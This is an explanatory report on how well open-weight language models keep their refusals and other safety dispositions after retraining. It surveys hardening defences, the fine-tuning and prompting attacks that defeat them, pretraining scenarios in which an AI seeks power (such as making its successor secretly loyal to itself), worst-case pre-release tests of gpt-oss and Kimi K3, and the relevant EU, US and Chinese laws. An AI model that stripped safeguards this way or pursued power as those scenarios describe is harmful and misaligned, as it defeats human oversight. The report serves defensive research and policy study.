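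Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the subject of power. They wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an acceptable action and one that serves its own ends, such as making its successor secretly loyal to itself. They also had other models generate millions of stories, articles and lecture transcripts in which AI systems choose well, and mixed these into pretraining at about 1% of the total. The documents reduced how often their 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the bad action, from 45% to 9% in scenarios the documents covered and from 40% to 6% in scenarios they did not. The improvement persisted after ordinary safety training, though scores on general tests were two to four points lower.

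These scenarios concern an AI system that seeks power for itself. Helping a human seize power is a different failing, though a developer could presumably generate documents about AI systems that refuse such requests from governors. The model also only chooses between two written options, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios measure inclination rather than what a model would do in a real task.

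Tice and colleagues offer only weak evidence that pretraining makes a good disposition last longer. Their models still behaved well after fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of harmless programming and quiz material. But models trained without the special documents also changed little, so this fine-tuning was too gentle to show whether the pretraining made a difference. The pretraining also did not prevent a known effect in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. The team did not test resistance to deliberate removal, but this result is a bad sign for it.

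Tice and colleagues' results on timing are also a problem for the reply. A model that received the good examples only in the last billion tokens of its base training did almost as well after safety training as one that received them throughout, making bad choices in 15.2% of scenarios compared with 13.2%. Developers can therefore add a disposition late and cheaply. But examples of AI systems behaving badly also had their largest effect on the base model when they came late, and Tice and colleagues have published documents of both kinds. At the prices they give, a billion tokens of training for a model of this size would cost about $65.

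## How well can a model be hardened against retraining?

Developers can usually make a model's safety behavior only slightly harder to remove. Most of the defenses that outside researchers have tested failed once the attacker trained for longer or tried something the developer hadn't planned for. Results are weaker for refusals, which are closest to the governor's case, than for dangerous knowledge.

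Most of these defenses start from a finished model, because repeating pretraining is expensive. The developer adds one more round of training before release.

### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training it to refuse, and then repeats two steps hundreds of times. First, the developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 updates. Then the developer measures how unsafe the copy has become, adjusts the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer, and discards the current copy.

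The outer step minimizes this sum:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term is the tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ averaged over several kinds of attack. This loss is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. The second term is high when hardening makes the original model worse at ordinary text or changes its internal activity on such text. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. It may not be feasible to compute exactly how a change in the original weights would carry through all 64 attack steps, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

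How well hardening works depends heavily on the definition of "unsafe." Tamirisa and colleagues tried rewarding the original model for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the error jumped during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would spread probability across many possible next words. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

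"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the knowledge-removal version of its hardening method, TAR, on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. It used up to 26 retraining attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. On questions about biology close to weapons work, where chance is 25%, the undefended model got 70.5% right. The hardened model got 28.1% right before the attacks and 35.2% on average afterwards. A model treated with an ordinary knowledge-removal method got 31.2% right before the attacks and 64.9% afterwards. TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss that few developers would accept in a product.

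TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time with the hardened model and 72.5% with the ordinary Llama. Hardening also lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3. The comparison with the knowledge results isn't quite even, because the team ran 100 rounds of hardening for refusals and 750 for knowledge. But the gap makes sense, since untraining a refusal is easier than teaching lost knowledge again.

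### Noise, unlearning and traps

Other defenses work on the model's internal activity. RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains the model until its activity on harmful answers resembles random noise, so that later fine-tuning has little to build on. The protection depends heavily on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. At one attack setting, a model hardened with one seed withstood three passes through the attacker's data, while the defense failed within one pass with another seed.

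*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability. RepNoise's harmfulness scores (lower is better) were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 in three runs of the same attack, while a new defense called BECON scored between 24.6 and 27.5. On the first run alone, RepNoise would have looked like the better defense, but it did worse in the other two.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Ordinary unlearning tends to leave the knowledge easy to recover, as the return to 64.9% suggests. Some newer versions try to prevent this by requiring the knowledge to stay lost when the weights change slightly in any direction. An attacker can still change the weights more than the developer allowed for.

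A last group of defenses is designed to ruin the model if an attacker removes its refusals. SEAM, for example, arranges the weights so that any update that improves the model's harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks. In principle, this would suit protective dispositions, because the developer wouldn't have to remove any skills in advance. If the aide removed such a model's refusals, the model would also lose its ability to write a decent letter.

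### Longer attacks and simpler ones

Developers of defenses usually test them against a fixed attack of their own choosing. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, and another team showed that this can be misleading by repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise with small changes, such as a different random seed, training software or data. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes overturned conclusions from the original tests.

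Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, then fine-tuned each hardened model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each attack made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, at one of three training speeds. Another model then scored the answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how useful they were. In all 72 runs, the hardened model scored higher after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.37.

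The defenses still helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six hardened models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unhardened one at 0.528, so hardening made almost no difference. But a defense called VAA kept a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. VAA also considerably reduced Zephyr's general ability. The hardened version started with 42.5% on a test of that ability, compared with 66.4% for the unhardened version.

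The results for traps were disappointing. On Zephyr, a trap called CTRAP let harmfulness rise from 0.03 to 0.52, while general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the retrained model was probably still useful. VAA was not designed as a trap, but it worked more like one on a Qwen model, where ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5% as harmfulness rose.

Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They ran each attack once, with one set of harmful examples, and measured ability with only 600 questions. They also didn't include TAR or RepNoise. But the attack was easy to run. O'Brien and colleagues ran about three times as many steps on a model of similar size in 17 hours on two GPUs, so a patient hobbyist could afford the attack.

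An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning on models hardened with TAR and SEAM. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate against a hardened Llama model rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. On a second set, it reached 96% with SEAM. These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. Still, ten variants chosen in advance achieved on average about 85% of the success rate of the full set.

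TAR did provide some protection, since the same attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the unhardened Llama. Kuo and colleagues also offer a partial fix: training the model against one of the two attacks lowers the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. But this is another defense built around an attack that its developers already know.

### Newer defenses

If training against short simulated attacks only protects a model from short attacks, developers could simulate longer ones. This takes a lot of compute with TAR, which computes a new attack for every defensive update to the model's weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change over many defensive updates. Each update trains the model to give safe answers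 with and without the recorded change added to its weights.

The PATCHER paper tests its method mainly on refusals. It fine-tunes hardened and ordinary versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on several collections of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on one collection, harmful requests succeeded 18.1% to 26.5% of the time across three tests with the PATCHER model, compared with 38.8% to 58.6% with the model given ordinary safety training. With TAR, which apparently made matters worse, they succeeded 79.6% to 93.5% of the time.

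The improvement depended on the attacker's data. When the attacker used a different dataset, PATCHER's figure on one test was 71.4%, only slightly below the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The developers also tested their own method on a small model, and the record of earlier defenses is a good reason to wait for outsiders to test it.

The most promising recent result on preventing a model from relearning dangerous knowledge comes from changing pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that pushed the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

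Retraining the suppressed one-billion-parameter model to predict papers well took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for a model that had only been filtered and 0.15 million for one that had been filtered and then put through ordinary unlearning. The advantage over filtering grew from a factor of three in the smallest model to a factor of twenty in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. Predicting papers well also isn't the same as regaining medical competence, and the suppressed model scored lower than the filtered one on medical questions throughout the attack.

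Even the durability of filtering is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. An adjustment that took little compute and left the model's answers unchanged let it learn a set of biology questions in 293 steps about as well as the unfiltered model did (69.3% correct, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model). It still scored somewhat lower on questions outside that set (54.0% against 60.0%).

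Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. That conclusion seems too strong for three short runs per model, especially since O'Brien and colleagues had used scientific texts for their attack, not the test questions themselves. Rosati and colleagues' mathematical argument is more general. They construct a simple model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in a single step, so proving that a model lacks certain knowledge does not prove that it will be slow to learn it.

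### Hardening the governor's refusal

None of these studies tested a refusal to help someone seize power. A developer could adapt TAR or PATCHER to the governor's case by writing requests for pretexts and unlawful orders, with both a refusal and a compliant answer for each. The simulated attacker would train on the compliant answers, and the developer would adjust the weights so that the model still refused. The examples would also have to include lawful requests for a recount, or the hardened model might learn to refuse any request about elections.

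Hardening a model is difficult because the defender has to guess how an attacker will retrain it. Someone who wants an obedient model may train it on examples that never mention politics. In the 2023 experiments, this kind of training removed ordinary refusals across many subjects. A defense trained only against political examples could fail to stop it. PATCHER's uneven results suggest that this concern is realistic, although those results cover ordinary harmful requests rather than political ones.

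The general-ability losses also matter more here than they would for a specialized safeguard. If hardening a model against misuse by governors made it noticeably worse at drafting everyone's letters, offices would prefer a competitor without the safeguard. The governor would too, and he could give quality as his reason.

### A cost that one person can pay for everyone

Casper and colleagues treat tamper resistance as a burden on the attacker. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" makes little sense without saying how much work and data someone would need to remove the safeguard, and how much ability the model would lose in the process. The hardened Llama that withstands 500 retraining steps may fail at 3,000, and the attacker chooses the number after seeing the weights. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks against machine learning for the rule of thumb that few realistic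 attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

A more informative test would therefore plot how harmful and how capable the model is after ten training steps, a hundred, a thousand and so on, and would plot the same curves for an unhardened version under the same attack. If the hardened and unhardened curves stay far apart over many steps, the defense has made the attack harder, though this result covers only the attacks that the tester tried.

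Even a large cost may not protect many people, because someone only has to pay it once per model. Suppose a new defense raised the price of removing a large model's safeguards from $2.50 to $25,000. That would deter most hobbyists, but not a state government. If one enthusiast or company paid and published the result, a thousand other people could download it for free. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards already exist, so plenty of people are willing to do this work for others.

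Hardening can still be useful. It may delay the first version of a model with the safety behavior removed, and whoever removes it has to start again with every new model. If no such version is public, hardening could keep a person from making a private one. It might also prevent accidental loss of safety behavior, since a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters won't keep training until the refusals break. However, these tests concentrated on deliberate attacks.

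A protective disposition might have another advantage if the developer hardens the political refusals separately. People who make stripped models usually check them against standard lists of harmful requests, which cover weapons and drugs but not stolen elections, so the political refusals might survive unnoticed in some of these models. That protection would probably last only until someone wanted to use the model for politics.

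### Encrypted weights and locked hardware

A different approach is to distribute weights that the recipient can run but not read. The developer would encrypt the file, and a chip would decrypt it only inside a protected area that the computer's owner cannot open. Cloud companies already offer chips with such areas, mainly so that customers can keep their data secret from the cloud company. Keeping the weights secret from someone who has the machine in front of them is harder, because that person can attack the chip itself. Using this approach to release large models to the public is still at the research stage.

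Another technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It needs no special chip, but it is still far too slow for everyday use with large language models.

Either method would remove much of what makes open weights useful. Researchers could not inspect a locked model, and the hospital could fine-tune it only if the developer had built in a way to do so. The model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so a law requiring such locks would restrict open release. As with the other defenses, one person could also defeat the lock for everyone by extracting the readable weights and publishing them.

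## What do laws in force require of open-weight developers?

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the American measures discussed here nor China's rules clearly require an open-weight model's refusals to continue after other people retrain it. The closest thing to such a requirement is one sentence in a voluntary European code. China does require refusals, but it requires them of chatbot services offered to the public, and they protect the state.

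| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Requires a disposition? | Must it survive modification? | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | No particular one | Not expressly | Partial exemption, lost if the model has systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No; refusal training is one option | Safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning | No general exemption |
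| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Applies from December 2 | Limits what systems may be used for | Probably not | Covers open-source systems, probably not bare weights |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No | No exemption |
| US Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | Voluntary for developers | No; concerns capabilities | No | Reportedly excluded |
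| China's generative AI measures | In force | Yes, for public services | No | Publishing weights alone probably falls outside |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Not as a legal duty | Not as a legal duty | Not binding |

### The EU's partial exemption

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 53 requires the provider (here, the original developer) to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties. None of the four duties concerns what the model must refuse.

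The exemption applies only if the license allows people to modify the model. A developer whose license prohibited removing the model's refusals might therefore lose the exemption. This could discourage developers from prohibiting removal, even if the legislature wants the refusals to last.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, a 27-billion-parameter model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would exceed the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. The models that hobbyists strip of safety behavior on a laptop may well fall below the threshold, while the largest open models are more likely to exceed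 it.

Article 55 requires providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold to test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It leaves the choice of mitigation to the provider, so it does not require a model to have a particular disposition. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists negative effects on democratic processes among the possible systemic risks, and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence risk. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they help courts interpret a law, and a regulator could use this one to argue that refusals anyone can remove in ten minutes do little to mitigate risk.

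That argument seems right to careful readers of the text, but it would not directly create a requirement that covers the governor's case. A provider could answer that it had mitigated the risk some other way, or that drafting unlawful orders falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. Meta declined to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Several of the companies whose open models people most often strip of safeguards have therefore not committed to following the code.

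Measure 5.1 of the code's safety chapter comes closest to requiring durable safeguards. Signatories whose models have systemic risk must make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take their release strategy into account. This should mean a tougher standard for open-weight models, because the attacker has the weights and unlimited time. But the code doesn't specify how many training steps or how expensive an attack a safeguard must withstand. A loose reading of "robust enough" would require very little, while a strict one could rule out open release of a dangerous model, because most hardening methods have done poorly in outside tests.

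The measure's examples of suitable safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering the training data, and holding back the weights at first. A signatory could choose data filtering for biology and never train the model to refuse.

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception on high-stakes decision-makers, so it might cover the letter that the governor's aide wants to send to a hesitant police commander. It would not obviously cover the petition to discard ballots. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists "lawlessness" as a model tendency that can create risk. A regulator who wanted models to have protective dispositions could build on that word, though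 no provision uses it to require refusals.

### What the Commission can do after publication

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

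For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order would apply only to the developer's own upload and any access it sells. The aide would still have a copy on their computer, and Article 93 applies to providers, which the aide is not. Copies that other people have uploaded to a model hub raise questions of hosting law. Someone who modifies the model may become a provider in some circumstances.

The process is also slow. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure, which is reasonable when a company's product is at stake, but by then a version with the safeguards removed will probably have been available for weeks. The threat of enforcement is still useful before release, because a developer that expects a fine has a reason to test more carefully or publish later.

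### The ban on intimate imagery

The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from December 2, 2026, targets a specific kind of output, so it seems closer to requiring a particular model behavior than anything in Article 55. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover prohibited practices, including this one, so someone who offers an open-source "undressing" app cannot use the license as a defense.

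The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and Recital 97 explains that a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, the prohibitions most naturally apply to the person who builds an app, and a developer who published the weights of the image model inside it probably owes no safeguard that survives retraining. If a supplier's position depends on whether it took reasonable precautions, a court might have to decide whether a filter that any user can delete counts as one. Such a ruling would be a useful precedent for text models, but it would concern images with an identifiable victim, which are much easier to recognize than text that gives a pretext for discarding ballots.

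### American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report on each new model at release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

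The statute does not exempt open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification and copying, which describes an open release. But the statute does not require models to refuse requests or safeguards to withstand modification. A developer could state in its framework that it publishes weights without tamper resistance, explain why, and still comply.

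However, SB 53 can make a developer's voluntary commitments enforceable, at least until the developer changes them. If a developer's framework commits it to testing each open model before release by retraining it for harm, skipping that test is a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

Even a broad framework would not cover the governor's plan. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage by certain means, such as weapons or cyberattacks. A governor who refuses to leave office and uses petitions and police orders to stay, without bloodshed, meets neither threshold.

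New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have been demanding for open-weight developers, who would have had to consider what people could do with a model once its safeguards were gone. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's.

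Under the first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. A certifier could have required tamper resistance, but certification would have been voluntary.

State officials can also use older laws. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims are based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. The case concerns a company's control over its own tests, so even a victory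 for the state would not settle what a developer must do after it publishes weights.

Congress could override the state laws. Since the November midterm elections, however, Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes.

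### The June 2026 order and the secret framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2. It directs federal agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. It does not require developers to train a model in any particular way. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026) said the order bars mandatory federal licensing or preclearance of model releases.

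The order did call for a voluntary framework for reviewing models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process that measures models' advanced cyber capabilities and determines which count as a "covered frontier model". This threshold depends on a model's capabilities, not on whether it would help any governor stay in office or refuse.

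Several news reports say the framework excludes open-weight models. A second Axios article titled *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* gives a similar account of what officials told companies that day. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

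The reported exclusion is likely real, but no first-hand source establishes it. All three reports rely on unnamed people describing White House meetings, so they corroborate one another less than they might appear to. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said publicly that the administration wants to support American open-source AI, which is consistent with the exclusion but does not confirm it. The framework's text would settle the matter, but the White House did not plan to release it. Mitchell reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for a copy. The framework was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

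If the reports are accurate, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Axios describes a 30-day government review before release. For an open-weight model, that review would be the last chance to fix a problem in every copy.

The best argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary program would miss many of the important open models anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says of models from Moonshot and Alibaba, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." He is right about Chinese developers, but OpenAI and other American companies also publish weights and could take part.

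*Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*, by Rozen and Godoy, describes a voluntary program in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists, tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, mainly for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Once weights are public, officials can run such tests without the developer's consent.

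American companies made further promises on September 29, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists internal controls during training and deployment, teams that check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and its controls seem designed for models that a company still operates.

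### China's mandated refusals

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate how models tend to behave. Providers of services to the public must prevent certain content, including content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets measurable targets for this. A provider should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The model should refuse no more than 5% of the questions from a second bank, made up of questions it ought to answer.

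The regulatory design here is close to what a mandate for protective dispositions would need, including the check against a model that refuses everything, but the content is not. Any government that can mandate refusals can choose which requests models must refuse. A model trained to protect state power may refuse to help a citizen organize against an official who has seized control, and may help the official instead.

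The measures also probably don't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, because they exclude organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They don't require refusals to persist after a model is modified, either. Nous Research retrained Qwen and nearly eliminated propaganda on the lab's own test, which suggests that Chinese law may have little influence on how a model behaves once its weights are abroad.

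The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, does not bind developers. TC260 began the series in 2024 as guidance, which gains legal force only if a law or regulator adopts it. TC260's recommendations on open models are fairly general. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to cooperate on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations.

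Tse and colleagues' own framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, is also voluntary but more specific about release. It recommends that open-weight models trigger extra precautions at a lower level of measured capability than closed models do. It leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes them worse.

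## Should developers have to attack their own models before publishing?

A developer that plans to publish a capable model should probably have to try retraining it to cause harm first, and report what happened. Tests of the unmodified model underestimate what other people could do with the weights. Deciding what result should count as passing is harder. A legislature could set a limit for dangerous capabilities, but if it required refusals to survive retraining, every current model might fail.

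Evaluators usually send a model requests and grade its answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst behavior found this way is only a lower bound on the worst behavior possible, because nobody can try every input. There are more possible 20-token inputs than particles in the known universe. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also change the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that a model that passed its evaluation may therefore lead to modified versions that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating those versions before people use them.

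In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the tester retrains the model before release, as an attacker might afterward. To measure how much difference tampering makes, Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress bioweapons-related knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then attacked the resulting versions in eleven ways. Five of the attacks changed only the input, and six changed the weights or the model's internal activity.

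The original Llama answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The most effective input attack brought the score of the best version from each method to between 27% and 39%, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The most effective tampering attack brought the score to at least 57% for seven of the eight methods. The exception was TAR, at 36%, but that model often had trouble producing fluent text. Fine-tuning could undo the leading methods within 16 steps.

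### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much larger test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They attacked the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

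The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly 0% despite OpenAI's extensive safety training, while scores on general benchmarks held up.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology relevant to weapons. They trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it public and in-house biology questions. In early experiments, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

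Four tests measured the result. One asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. Testing only the released model would therefore have revealed almost nothing about its knowledge of the subject. The retrained model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

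OpenAI compared these scores with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often only by a little. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with web access.

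Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model had a command line and a web browser, with pages containing the solutions blocked. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints.

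Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It also used its time poorly and abandoned promising approaches, which training on more puzzles did not fix. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but probably not on a live system, where someone might notice.

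The test also gave OpenAI information about its data filtering that it could not have learned from the filter alone. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in pretraining by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. Halving the material was probably not enough, since the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a clear effect.

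### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI considered in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not, even with OpenAI's own training tools. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

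Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the abstract of the conference version (Wallace et al., 2026), they no longer mention the decision and write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. The test was one consideration among several, and no rule required OpenAI to act on a bad result.

The study is a serious attempt at a worst case, but it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker could try putting the filtered documents back. They also did not retrain the competing models, which made those models look less dangerous than they are. Retraining them would probably have made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to existing risk, so the omission doesn't undermine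 OpenAI's conclusion.

A bigger concern is that OpenAI chose the attack, the comparison models and the danger level, and then judged the result, while it had a product to release. SecureBio's involvement and the published detail partly offset this. An appendix to the model card lists which recommendations OpenAI did and did not adopt.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. On July 23, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, reported on the hosted model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested only cybersecurity, and only part of that, citing the specifics of the model's hosting setup.

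Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The average overstates how close it came to finishing on the other attempts, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes.

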